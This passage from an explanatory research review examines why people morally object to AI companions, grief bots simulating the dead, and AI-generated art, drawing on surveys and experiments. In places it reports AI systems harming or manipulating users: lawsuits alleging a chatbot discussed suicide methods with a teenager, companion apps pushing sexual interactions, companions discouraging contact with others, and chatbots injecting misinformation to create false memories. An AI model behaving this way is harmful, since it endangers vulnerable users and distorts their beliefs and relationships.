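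People called romance with a robot unnatural more often than any other use on the list. Emotional support in a crisis scored slightly above the midpoint of 4, although a majority called that unnatural too. Only about 70 people rated each use, so chance may explain the small differences among the first three rows, but the gap between romance and emotional support is much too large for that.

The survey did not ask about ordinary friendship with a chatbot. The closest evidence concerns children. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 79% of parents of teenagers were comfortable with their child using a chatbot to search for information, but only 28% were comfortable with casual conversation and 45% were not. For emotional support, 18% were comfortable and 58% were not, making it the only one of eight uses that a majority of parents rejected. Parents with household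 incomes under $30,000 were more open to it (30%), perhaps because they find it harder to pay for a therapist. However, a parent who rejects a use is deciding for their own child and may have no moral view about what other families do.

### How many people have a companion?

Estimates of how many Americans use AI companions depend heavily on the definition. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of respondents had tried a companion app, and 8% called themselves frequent users.

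Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of adult internet users as companion users, a category that could include someone who once asked ChatGPT for a joke. Among these users, 31% (about 8% of all adult internet users) consider their AI a friend, 20% (about 5%) have used it when lonely, and 9% (about 2%) have used it for romantic chat.

The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a 'romantic relationship'* reported a much higher figure, from a survey in which 28% said they had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. In The Skeptic's *There are serious ethical implications to sexualising AI chatbots*, the ethicist Aaron Rabinowitz called the study deeply flawed, and the number is hard to believe given the other surveys.

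In Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), 88% of respondents said they were "not likely at all" to consider one. That answer describes their own plans, and people can reject something for themselves without objecting to it morally. Most would probably give the same answer about joining a monastery without thinking it wrong to join one.

Use is more common among young people. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), by Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's media, found that 72% of teenagers had tried one. The group's census, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI.

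### Does harm explain the objection?

Many people think AI companions are bad for their users. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a June 2026 survey, 39% of adults said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. The worry is not simply a fear of the unfamiliar, because adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support more than older adults do, and 49% of them said hurt while 23% said help.

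But harm alone doesn't explain why people reject romance and tolerate emotional support. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, similar shares called the two risky (42% for robot romance and 37% for crisis support). People also opposed robot romance almost exactly as much as surgery by a robot with no doctor present, which scored 1.90, even though 96% called the surgery risky.

The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts how acceptable a personal use is from the share of respondents who ticked each quality. Robot romance scored 2.36 points lower on acceptability than crisis support. By this formula, most of that gap, about 1.4 points, comes from the smaller benefit people see in romance. Another 0.6 comes from its perceived unnaturalness, 0.3 from perceived dishonesty and only 0.05 from perceived risk.

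These are correlations, and uses that seem unnatural also tend to seem useless, so the formula can't cleanly separate the two. Someone may refuse to tick "beneficial" for a robot girlfriend because the idea revolts them. "Risky" is also a narrow word for harm because it suggests accidents, while critics of companions are often worried about harm that develops more slowly.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes possible harms to users, to their relationships with other people and to society, but doesn't test whether they occur. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) object that companies exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a commodity. Their objection is partly about harm, but it also resembles a taboo trade-off, because charging a monthly fee for affection puts a price on something people don't like to see priced.

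Users sometimes notice the commercial motive themselves. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of an online community for people with AI partners, 2.3% of posts raised concerns about emotional manipulation by companies. One person described a new "push for sexual interactions that wasn't there before".

### Is the affection a lie?

A chatbot can write "I missed you" without being able to miss anyone. In a study in the *Archives of Sexual Behavior*, the limitation people mentioned most often was that AI is "just a machine" and cannot return a person's feelings, according to a summary by the blogger dll2131 in *From Friends to Lovers*.

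By itself, this is only a reason not to want one. It becomes a moral objection if someone is deceiving someone else, but surprisingly few people seem to think that is happening. Only 19% of Eriksson's participants called AI romance by voice or text dishonest, whereas 84% said that about using AI to improve a dating profile. But the question was about the user's conduct, and a person who thinks the company is lying to a lonely man may not want to call the man dishonest.

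The user may still be deceiving himself. According to the University of Warsaw, the philosopher Emilia Kaczmarek argues that self-deception is sometimes wrong, for instance when wishful thinking keeps people from noticing what they are doing to others. But many users don't seem deceived. In the Elon University survey, only 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. One user wrote that it doesn't, but that it is "good at making me feel like it does".

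Few people appear to worry about the machine's own feelings. Eriksson's participants rated it far more acceptable to delete a companion that says it has developed feelings and asks not to be "killed" (4.75) than to have a relationship with an AI companion.

### Replacing other people

Reinecke and Earp point out that people expect different things of different relationships. This may help explain why people accept emotional support from AI so much more readily than romance. They already accept comfort from helpline strangers who may be reading from a script and will not remember them next week, but they expect a lover to choose them, and usually to choose nobody else.

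Some people see an AI lover as a rival. In a poll by the commercial firm Talker Research, 24% of Americans said that flirting with AI counts as cheating. Younger people were more likely to think so, and 36% of Generation Z said that getting romantic with AI would be a dealbreaker in a relationship. Generation Z was also the most likely to report having had such conversations, at 27%. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), some users also wondered whether it was ethical to have a human partner and an AI one at once, and one thought her AI partner should have been loyal to her.

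There is weak evidence that AI companions harm couples. Leodex's *Study* describes a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Half of the regular companion users hid their use at least partly from their partner, and frequent users reported 46% lower relationship stability. However, people already in unhappy relationships may be more likely to turn to AI companions.

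*Moral Psychology of Sex Robots* (Koverola et al., 2020) reports an experiment in which people read stories about someone visiting a brothel. The stories varied whether the sex worker was a human or a robot, and whether the client was married. Readers judged the client less harshly for paying for a robot, especially if he was married. So replacing a person with a robot can make an act seem less wrong. But it also removes the person who might be exploited, so the experiment does not hold harm constant, and the result fits the view that harm matters.

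### Degrading, or just weird?

If purity drives the objection, people should condemn an AI romance even when it neither hurts nor replaces anyone. The 97% figure for unnaturalness makes this plausible, as do some people's comments. One participant in the Elon survey, who had used AI for some personal purpose, wrote that the idea of it "being anything personal is abhorrent to me".

"Unnatural" can mean contaminating or just odd. In Syracuse University's *Communications, Law & Policy Researcher Examines Use of AI* (2026), Ortiz reports that many young adults in her survey called AI romance "weird, unacceptable, not a normal thing to do". Of these descriptions, only "unacceptable" is clearly a moral judgment. Gray and Keeney criticized studies of purity for confusing impurity with strangeness, which is a risk here because romance with a machine is so strange.

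Most people called AI emotional support unnatural but still found it acceptable on average, which is another reason to doubt that they treat nature as a sacred value. Perceived unnaturalness makes a use less acceptable, but enough benefit can apparently make up for it, which shouldn't happen with a sacred value.

Rabinowitz makes a version of the degradation argument that does not depend on disgust. In The Skeptic, he argues that a relationship with an AI is one-sided in ways that are likely to encourage vices, whether or not the AI is a person. A man who spends five years with a partner that never disagrees with him may become a worse person. This is a claim about harm to character, which researchers could test by following users over time.

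A better experiment on purity would tell one group of participants that an AI is a language tutor and another group that the same AI is a lover. Both groups would read that its users had stayed healthy and sociable for ten years. If people condemned only the lover, and said they believed the record, harm could not be the reason. The researchers would also need a version with a human lover, to check that people were not just objecting to the user's love life.

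### Lawsuits and campaigns

The public fight has mostly been about children. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October on claims including negligence, defective design and deceptive trade practices. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a companion app, had discussed methods with him and become his closest confidant. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in late 2025, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

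These complaints are framed in terms of harm, as lawsuits almost have to be. A court can compensate a family for a death caused by a badly designed product, but it has no remedy for the desecration of love. We therefore can't tell from the pleadings what most outraged the parents or the public who read about the cases. The settlements also don't establish that the chatbots caused the deaths.

Campaigners can say what they like, so their language is better evidence. Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) states that AI companionship is "not safe for anyone under 18". The children's mental health organisation CHC notes that the group has also backed legislation to ban companions for minors. Its chief executive, James Steyer, complained in a Common Sense Media (2026) press release that "the guardrails simply haven't caught up", which implies that better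 safeguards would help.

Support for banning AI companions for everyone under 18 tells us little about whether someone would forbid them to adults. Societies also forbid children to buy alcohol without regarding alcohol itself as sacrilegious.

The year before, in a Common Sense Media announcement, Steyer had used somewhat different language, describing a generation "replacing human connection with machines, outsourcing empathy to algorithms", an objection that even perfect guardrails would not address. Religious and pro-family critics go further. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates*, a report on people who have AI romances while in real relationships, uses the phrase "Counterfeit Love" in the heading of its introduction. Calling something counterfeit implies that it is bad however well it is made, and worse if it is made very well. This comes closest to sacred-value language, although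 the report also examines how companions disrupt real relationships.

The campaigners who have got furthest have focused on harm to minors and said little about sacredness. Sacred objections may still be common, since most opponents of AI companionship in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* said their opposition was absolute. But campaigners who want a law have good reason to lead with the argument that persuades the most people, and nearly everyone agrees that teenagers' deaths should be prevented.

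### What users get out of it

The simplest defence of AI companions comes from the therapist quoted in the title of TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'*. About three-quarters of the users in the Elon survey said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, while 16% said they felt worse. One wrote that poor health kept them isolated and that they relied on AI for their social needs, so they might find it hard to go out and meet people instead.

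Users' reports give only partial support to the fear that AI companions crowd out friends. Only 6% of users in Elon's survey said their AI had at times discouraged them from talking to others, and 59% would rather talk to friends and family than to AI. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that companions supplemented people's human networks rather than replaced them. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), some users rehearsed difficult conversations and grew more confident with people, but others withdrew or described their use as addictive. Some users have happily given up on human partners, including a woman in the community that *My Boyfriend is AI* studied, who compared her choice to picking filet mignon over a gas-station hotdog.

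All of these people chose to use companions and are describing their own experience, so experiments deserve more weight. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, found that those who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. The researchers did not control how much people used it, so loneliness may have driven the heavy use. The same problem affects the Common Sense Media census, in which 45% of children who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of the rest. A companion could well relieve loneliness for an evening but deepen it over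 a year, and nobody has run a trial long enough to rule that out.

### Shame and secrecy

Users of AI companions know that other people disapprove of them. One young adult interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) had watched videos mocking people who seek emotional support from AI, and read comments saying that they do it because no one loves them. She began to wonder whether what she was doing was okay. Another said the worst part of the relationship was that "you can't tell anyone". Participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) hid their relationships so that friends and family would not call them delusional, and some in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described severe consequences when others found out.

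*'My Dataset of Love'* (2025) found no evidence of stigma among its interviewees, but they talked enthusiastically about their AI partners on social media, and people willing to do that are probably the least ashamed.

Someone who jokes that a man has an AI girlfriend because no woman would have him is calling him a loser, but may not think he has done anything morally wrong. Such contempt can still make moral condemnation more likely. Rozin and his colleagues suggested that people moralize an activity more readily when those who do it are already stigmatized.

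Stigma also discourages people from saying that AI companions have helped them. Opposition to IVF faded partly because parents could show their neighbours a healthy child. A widower whose chatbot helped him cope is likely to keep quiet about it, so his neighbours hear only about harms, such as a teenager's death.

### What would a safe companion change?

If ten years of good trials showed that AI companions cause no dependence or self-harm, parents would have less reason to forbid them, although many would still want their children to practise on human friends. Lawsuits would dwindle, and campaigns against companions would lose their best argument. Most of the opposition to using them for emotional support should fade, since many people already accept this use and those who object tend to worry about its effects on users.

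Romance would gain much less. By Eriksson's formula, its rating would rise only from 2.1 to about 2.6 if nobody thought romance by voice or text was risky. If people also saw as much benefit in it as they see in crisis support, it would reach about 3.6, and if nobody thought it dishonest either, about 3.9, still just short of the midpoint. The formula describes differences between uses in a single survey, so it is a rough guide to the effect of changing one product. It suggests that proof of benefit would do more for AI romance than proof of safety.

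Iris would want to know who was profiting from the companion, and might accept it if a hospital offered it free. People who think flirting with AI is cheating would have no reason to change their minds, because making the companion safer or more charming doesn't make the relationship less of an affair. They might object more as the product improved, since a better chatbot competes more with a human partner. Tom would still object. It is unclear how many people are like him, because researchers surveying attitudes to companions have not yet asked absolute opponents the kind of follow-up questions that led many opponents of GM food to admit exceptions.

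## Why do some people find simulations of the dead wrong?

A grief bot is an AI system that imitates a particular dead person in conversation. Its maker gives a language model a description of the person and samples of their writing, and the model answers in a similar style. Startups build these simulations from emails, photos and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. Some products only replay answers the person recorded, while others generate sentences the person never said.

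A custom-made simulation can be expensive. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of more than 600 Chinese orders in one year, at prices from several thousand to tens of thousands of yuan. But mourners can also make one with an ordinary chatbot. Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 users in China for *Remember You*, and 17 had used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant.

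Some people help make their own simulations before they die. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of Michael Bommer, who worked with the company Eternos on a version of himself. In other cases the dead person has no say. Joshua Barbeau used a website called Project December to simulate his late fiancée, and strangers made videos of the dead Chinese singer Qiao Renliang, whose family objected.

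People may object to a simulation even if the person agreed to it before death, because the company may later change the model or a relative may take over the account. Shi and DiFranzo examined the public documents of 93 products, including pet memorials and general tools for copying a person's voice or personality. For 82 of the products, the documents contained little information about who had the authority to create a simulation. Some companies may have checks that they don't publish.

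### What people owe the dead

People generally think they have duties to the dead. They carry out wills and keep deathbed promises, even when nobody would know if they didn't. They also think remains deserve respect. Mutilating the corpse of a man with no family would hurt no living person, but most people would call it wrong and many countries would prosecute it.

A dead woman's children may feel much the same about her messages and voice recordings as they do about her body. The ethicists Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi have proposed that companies should treat such data somewhat as museums treat human remains. Someone who accepts this comparison could object to a grief bot on grounds of purity, finding it degrading even if it comforted everyone who used it. Gray and Schein, who trace moral judgments to perceived harm, would probably reply that people see the dead woman herself as the victim.

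Mourning also involves ritual, and people can be protective of rituals. In *When Alterations Are Violations*, Stein, Schroeder and colleagues argue that a group's rituals come to represent its sacred values, so even a small or helpful change seems like an attack on those values. They tested this in seven studies with 4,213 people.

In one study, 90 Jewish and 96 Muslim participants read about a proposed American law that would require a medical professional to perform circumcisions in a hospital. Each participant saw two social media posts by leaders of their own religion, one supporting the law and one opposing it. More than 80% of each group agreed that the change would be safer. Jewish participants, who described their ceremony as more ritualised, were still angrier at the supporter (3.1 out of 7) than at the opponent (2.3). Muslim participants were almost equally angry at both. This suggests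 that people can resent a change they believe is beneficial, although the anger was mild, with even the 3.1 average below the midpoint of the scale.

In another study, 2,444 people, 731 of them Jewish, imagined going to a neighbour's Passover meal. The Seder plate holds six symbolic foods, such as a roasted bone and a hard-boiled egg. The researchers replaced anywhere from none to all six with foods such as peanut butter and spaghetti. Among Jewish participants, the first replacement caused the most anger, and each further one added less anger. On the fitted curve, one replacement produced more than half as much anger as six.

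This looks like the quantity insensitivity that Baron and Spranca found with protected values. But a straight line, with each replacement adding the same amount of anger, fitted the answers almost as well as the curve. The study is good evidence that changing the plate causes some outrage, but weaker evidence that the number of changes hardly matters.

Good intentions only partly excused changing a ritual. When 604 Americans read about a citizen's behavior during the Pledge of Allegiance, they were angrier at one who stayed seated to try to help the country than at one who stood as usual. They were angrier still at one who stayed seated to weaken the country, but they forgave one who stayed seated because of an injured leg.

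None of the seven studies involved a funeral or any other mourning rite, and a grief bot doesn't have to change one. A widow can bury her husband with all the customary prayers and talk to a chatbot version of him a month later. If Stein and his colleagues are right, a bot that delivers the eulogy should cause more outrage than one she talks to at home.

### Consent changes people's minds

De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* summarises the clearest evidence on acceptance, an experiment by the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki. In August 2023, 222 American adults read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends see a company's advertisement for a service that would recreate her as a "virtual android" from the data she left behind.

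Participants rated how socially acceptable this would be, first without knowing Catherine's wishes and then assuming her parents had agreed. Finally, Iwasaki told a random half that Catherine had agreed to it while alive, and the other half that she had refused.

| What participants knew | Share who called it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes were unknown | 11% |
| Her parents had agreed | 27% |
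| Catherine had agreed | 58% |
| Catherine had refused | 3% |

Catherine's wishes made the most difference to participants who had at first called the idea unacceptable. This suggests that many of them had no fixed objection to simulating the dead, because an absolute opponent like Tom would presumably reject Catherine's simulation whatever she had signed.

De Gruyter reports that about 40% of participants did not find the simulation acceptable even with her consent. But that group includes people who chose the neutral midpoint, and Iwasaki didn't ask whether participants would prohibit the service no matter how great its benefits. So we don't know how many opposed it absolutely, or even how many saw it as a moral question.

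The 3% figure may reflect a sacred value that protects the wishes of the dead, rather than one that forbids imitation itself. To test this, a researcher would have to ask people whether they would override Catherine's refusal for a large benefit, such as preventing her mother's suicide.

Religious participants rated the idea about the same as everyone else. This is surprising if beliefs about the sanctity of the dead drive the objection, but a sample of 222 could easily miss a modest difference. If they were in Catherine's place, 59% of participants would not want their friends to recreate them and 28% would agree to it. Only 17% would agree if they were her parents.

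Lu and her colleagues asked more open-ended questions in interviews with 25 people in Guangdong, China, in October 2024. Few rejected grief bots outright. Most said their view depended on whether the dead person had consented, who was using the bot and how that user was coping. Many thought only close family should have access, though others wanted to leave the decision to the user. One person wondered whether making an AI version of his grandfather would disrespect him, and another saw no point in bringing back someone who was gone. All 25 had university degrees, and the sample is too small to estimate how common each view is.

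There is even less evidence about money. Iwasaki's story mentions an advertisement, but he did not vary the price, and nobody seems to have tested experimentally whether people object more to a grief bot that carries advertising. Catherine's friends are the users in every version of the story, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would be more lenient towards a husband or child who used the bot.

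Several of Lu's interviewees brought up money, but they worried mainly that poor families would miss out or that fraudsters would cheat mourners. One wanted the government to provide the service cheaply or for free. People who complain that the price is too high probably don't think it is wrong to pay for a conversation with the dead.

### Dignity, consent and advertising

The dead cannot correct a simulation or withdraw from it. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) warns that a bot could make false or offensive statements in a dead person's name, and that users could degrade the dead by acting out fantasies with the bot. The paper discusses a proposal for "mutual consent", under which both the dead person and the user must have agreed.

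*Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) defends these avatars by comparing them to theatre. Actors take liberties when they play dead people, and audiences do not demand perfect accuracy. The paper argues for a similar standard when a therapist uses an avatar in private to help a mourner. In one existing method, a deepfake gives the therapist the dead person's appearance, but the therapist controls the conversation. The comparison is a good defence of a supervised session, but a weaker defence of a product that lets strangers make a dead singer appear to say things he never said, against his family's wishes.

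Dakota Digital Academy's *Ghostbots harmful or a new afterlife* argues that many fears about harm to the dead, including commodification, are overblown. It takes more seriously the risk that a bot could damage someone's reputation, for example if the simulation of a murdered woman behaved odiously.

Other critics object to the business itself. The researchers Divon and Pentzold use the term "spectral labor" for the way companies make money from the photos, recordings and posts of the dead without their consent, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificially Alive*. Researchers at the University of Cambridge imagined a simulated grandmother who starts recommending a food delivery service in her own voice. Her grandson might be appalled that the company is using his love for her to sell takeaways, which is close to a taboo trade-off. Paying for the bot seems less likely to offend him, since families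 already pay undertakers and stonemasons without feeling that they have sold their dead.

### Does a grief bot block mourning?

Critics fear that a bot that always answers will stop bereaved people from gradually adjusting to life without the person who died. One of Lu's interviewees thought it could keep people trapped in the past. Another thought a bereaved parent who spoke of going home to be with a dead child would seem crazy to others. That judgment is as much about strangeness as about harm.

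According to the theory of continuing bonds, which Li and Lan draw on, keeping up a relationship with a dead person is a normal part of grief. People do this when they visit a grave or reread old letters. Many grief researchers reject the idea that mourners must break their tie to the dead.

Most of the 26 users in Li and Lan's study said their bots comforted them. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the simulation, she felt as if her grandmother was forgiving her, although she knew it wasn't real. Another user called her bot a crutch. A third had tried to talk to a friend about her grandfather, but the friend told her that what was done was done. Users also worried about becoming dependent. A man who had simulated a dead friend was afraid of growing attached to the bot and getting hurt again.

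These interviews show that some people find grief bots helpful, but they don't show how most mourners would react. Li and Lan recruited online and included only people who had used a bot for at least a month, so their sample probably left out people who tried one and hated it. The 16 participants in *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) had also agreed in advance to talk to a simulation. Li and Lan say the long-term effects on grief remain unclear.

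### Helena Ward on memory

In a paper published in November 2026, the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward argues that grief bots can cause "mnemonic distortion", in which a bot's inventions become part of how a user remembers the dead person. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) explains the argument.

Some of a bot's replies reflect what the dead person wrote, some extrapolate from it, and some are invented. They all sound like the person, so the accurate replies make the invented ones easier to believe. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well. Most of it matches what you know, so you also accept the new passages, including a few the biographer made up. Mourners can't easily check the replies, because grief can cloud their thinking and they can't ask the person who died.

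Ward accepts that memory is unreliable even without chatbots, and that a brother's version of a family story can change how someone remembers their father. But a person who talks to a simulation of their father did not write its replies and cannot easily check them. A photograph is safer because it adds no new claims about him.

One of Li and Lan's interviewees showed an old photo to a chatbot simulating her grandmother. The bot replied that the day had been windy, and that the granddaughter had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had invented it. A false memory might begin this way, though hers wasn't quite one because she was still in doubt. Another woman said she was gradually forgetting her father's sternness because she didn't want him to be like that. People idealise the dead without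 chatbots too, so the bot may only have contributed to her forgetting.

Experimental evidence also supports part of Ward's argument. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and his colleagues in which chatbots introduced small errors into conversations. However, the chatbots were designed to mislead, and the experiment did not test memories of a dead relative.

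Ward thinks the risk depends on how the bot is designed. A bot that quoted only real messages, or clearly marked what it had made up, would avoid much of the problem. Making the bot more lifelike would not help, because its inventions would be more convincing.

### Where people already talk to the dead

If people objected to simulations of the dead because they objected to any conversation with the dead, the objection should be weak where such conversations are ordinary. Many Japanese families keep an altar at home, where they speak to dead relatives and offer them food. *The image of the soul and the memorial services* (Shiraiwa, 2024) surveyed 283 bereaved Japanese people about such offerings and grave visits, and about the idea that the dead need them.

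Japanese mourners also use machines. At a centuries-old Tokyo temple described by the German broadcaster DW, visitors present an electronic card, and a robotic system fetches the urn while a screen shows pictures of the dead person. Orita's *How are digital remains perceived by the bereaved family?* surveyed people who had lost a close relative in 2020 or 2021. Of their comments about the data their relatives left behind, 58.3% were positive and 6.4% were negative. Some of the negative comments expressed concern for the dead person's privacy.

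In Japanese surveys from 2021 to 2023, at most 6.6% of respondents were willing to interact with an AI version of a dead person. In a February 2025 survey of 1,000 people, 30–40% were receptive to AI-generated images and videos of historical figures and ancestors, but fewer accepted chatting with them. These figures suggest that a tradition of talking to ancestors does not by itself make people welcome a grief bot, though they don't show a moral taboo.

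Some people find simulations of the dead wrong, perhaps because a grief bot replies in words that neither the mourner nor the dead person chose, whereas a mourner speaking at an altar imagines any reply herself.

### The dead, the machine or the sale?

The best-supported explanation is that people object to someone else speaking for the dead without permission. This fits the large effect of Catherine's consent and the contrast in Japan between keeping a relative's data and chatting with a simulation. The use of a machine matters less in itself, since people accept a machine that fetches an urn, but a machine can be used to speak for the dead more cheaply and more often than any actor. There is the least evidence that people object to the sale, and the method of payment may matter more than the price.

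An experiment could separate these explanations. Participants would read about a widow who hears the same comforting words in her husband's voice from either an actor or a chatbot. The researchers would vary whether the husband had agreed to the imitation and whether the widow got the service free, paid for it or heard advertisements in his voice. They would ask whether the service should be illegal however much it helped her. People who absolutely oppose imitating the dead would reject every version, while those who object only to the machine would accept the actor.

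## Why is AI-generated art treated as a moral matter?

An image generator can imitate thousands of living artists for anyone who asks, whereas a grief bot usually serves only a few mourners. Many of those artists call the imitation theft. Audiences often don't notice that a work is AI-generated. In 2025, The Velvet Sundown passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify before the people behind the band confirmed that AI had generated its music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*.

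Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an unusually large test of whether people can tell AI-generated art from human art. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 made with image generators, and asked readers which were which. The median score among 11,123 respondents was 60%, against 50% for guessing. The organiser left out generated pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands, so the test was harder than spotting AI pictures on social media.

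Respondents also named their favourite picture and rated AI art "on an artistic level". Among those who gave it the lowest rating, 47% chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite, and 80% of these believed a human had made it. So more than a third of this group unknowingly chose an AI picture as their favourite.

People who can't tell AI art from human art can still object to how it was made without being hypocrites. British abolitionists in the 1790s refused to buy sugar from slave plantations, though it tasted the same as any other sugar. But the blog asked about artistic merit, not right and wrong, so we can't tell from its figures how many respondents objected on moral grounds.

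### What a label changes

Other researchers show people the same work under different labels. In four experiments with 1,708 participants, reported in *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) found that people liked an artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. The researchers think people are defending the belief that humans are special, since artistic creativity was one of the last abilities that seemed uniquely human. In support of this, Chen and colleagues note that the label had the strongest negative effect among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

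The penalty for disclosing AI use is usually modest. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Telling readers that AI was used lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. Ratings fell even when AI had only helped a human author, apparently because the text seemed less authentic. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had 556 people judge passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and imitations by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. The labels shifted preferences towards the passages labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points.

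Some smaller studies report much larger effects. In *Will people embrace AI art?* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues showed 60 Chinese students 80 AI-generated paintings, half of them labelled with an invented painter's name. The students found the paintings with a painter's name more beautiful by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect by psychologists' standards. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis, found only small average effects on perception and emotion, and a moderate one on how meaningful people find a work. The size of the bias varied with age and with the style of art.

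Experiments on AI music have had mixed results. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, describe two from 2024. In the first, listeners rated electronic dance music no lower when they knew AI had made it. The second had 1,248 German-speaking participants, according to the working paper *When Music is Made by AI*. They preferred AI songs to human ones, but when they learned where the songs came from, they became less keen to hear them again and less willing to pay. The drop came mainly from pop listeners.

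All these experiments measure how much people value a work, but people can value a work less without thinking that anyone did wrong. The neuroscientist Ionela Bara asked about morality directly in three experiments with 100 people each, described in her Scientific American article *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*. In the first, participants saw AI pictures in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half also read a short account of how a generator learns from a large set of art images and their descriptions, including artists' names. Those who read it found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially if someone was making money or gaining prestige from them.

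The account didn't mention consent or payment, and Sorolla died in 1923, so participants were not simply defending a living painter's income. They may have been thinking of other artists in the training data. Bara writes that the pictures' aesthetic appeal did not change, but the abstract of her preprint, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, reports that aesthetic appeal also fell in some contexts. Her third experiment used a rapid sorting task and found no strong automatic tendency to link human art with "good" or AI art with "bad". She concludes that people learn their moral resistance to AI art over time.

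### Theft, lost work and the missing maker

In late 2022 a man announced on Twitter that he had spent a weekend making a children's book with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces some of the replies. One person called the book "disgusting and a slap in the face" to people who do their own work and pay illustrators. Another accused him of using a machine to scrape the work of living artists to avoid paying them. Someone else asked what would happen to artists who were already underpaid. These replies combine several objections that would need different remedies.

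One reason AI-generated art is treated as a moral matter is that companies took artists' work without asking or paying. *AI Art is Theft* (2024) argues that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study with queer artists, one participant said that asking for consent would make generative AI feel "a lot more ethical". She would still worry that people might use a model trained on her art to make pictures that degrade others.

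Artists also object to losing their livelihoods, and a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could still replace an illustrator. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026, of whom 54% said AI had reduced their income and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. Consent may not help much because, as *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) points out, an artist who agrees to training today may regret it when a later model can do her job.

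Finally, some people think that art without a human maker is empty, or even an insult. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Human End?*, interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. One said she draws a forest from a particular place where she has stood, whereas AI generates what a forest "statistically looks like". That is mostly a complaint about quality. It becomes moral when someone feels wronged, like the painter who said that hearing people call AI collages creative "feels like an insult to years of training".

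### What is left after consent and pay?

The third objection would still apply even if companies licensed every picture and no artist lost work. Nobody seems to have asked people in an experiment whether generated art would still be wrong under both conditions, but several studies have partly tested this.

The marketing researcher David Schweidel and his colleagues found that people would pay more for an AI-generated product if the artist it imitated was compensated, according to Emory University's *AI Art*. People preferred that the artist receive a royalty for each use rather than a flat fee.

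Zhang and colleagues asked 120 students to choose between pairs of paintings, one labelled as the work of a company's employees and the other as AI's. To vary the threat to artists' jobs, they told half the students that the company wanted AI to lighten its artists' workload, and the rest that it might cut the artists' jobs. Students who expected job cuts chose the AI label much less often, by 1.26 standard deviations. Even with most of the threat removed, the other students chose the human label more often than the AI label, though they weren't told how the AI had learned to paint.

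Artists disagree about how far payment would resolve their objections to AI training. The table groups 252 artists' answers to a question about fair compensation for such training, as reported in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025).

| Answer | Share of artists |
|---|---|
| Some form of payment, such as a fee, a royalty or a tax | 35% |
| No payment, but nobody should profit from the model | 27% |
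| Would give the work freely or needs no profit | 25% |
| Rejects every option listed | 10% |
| Other | 3% |

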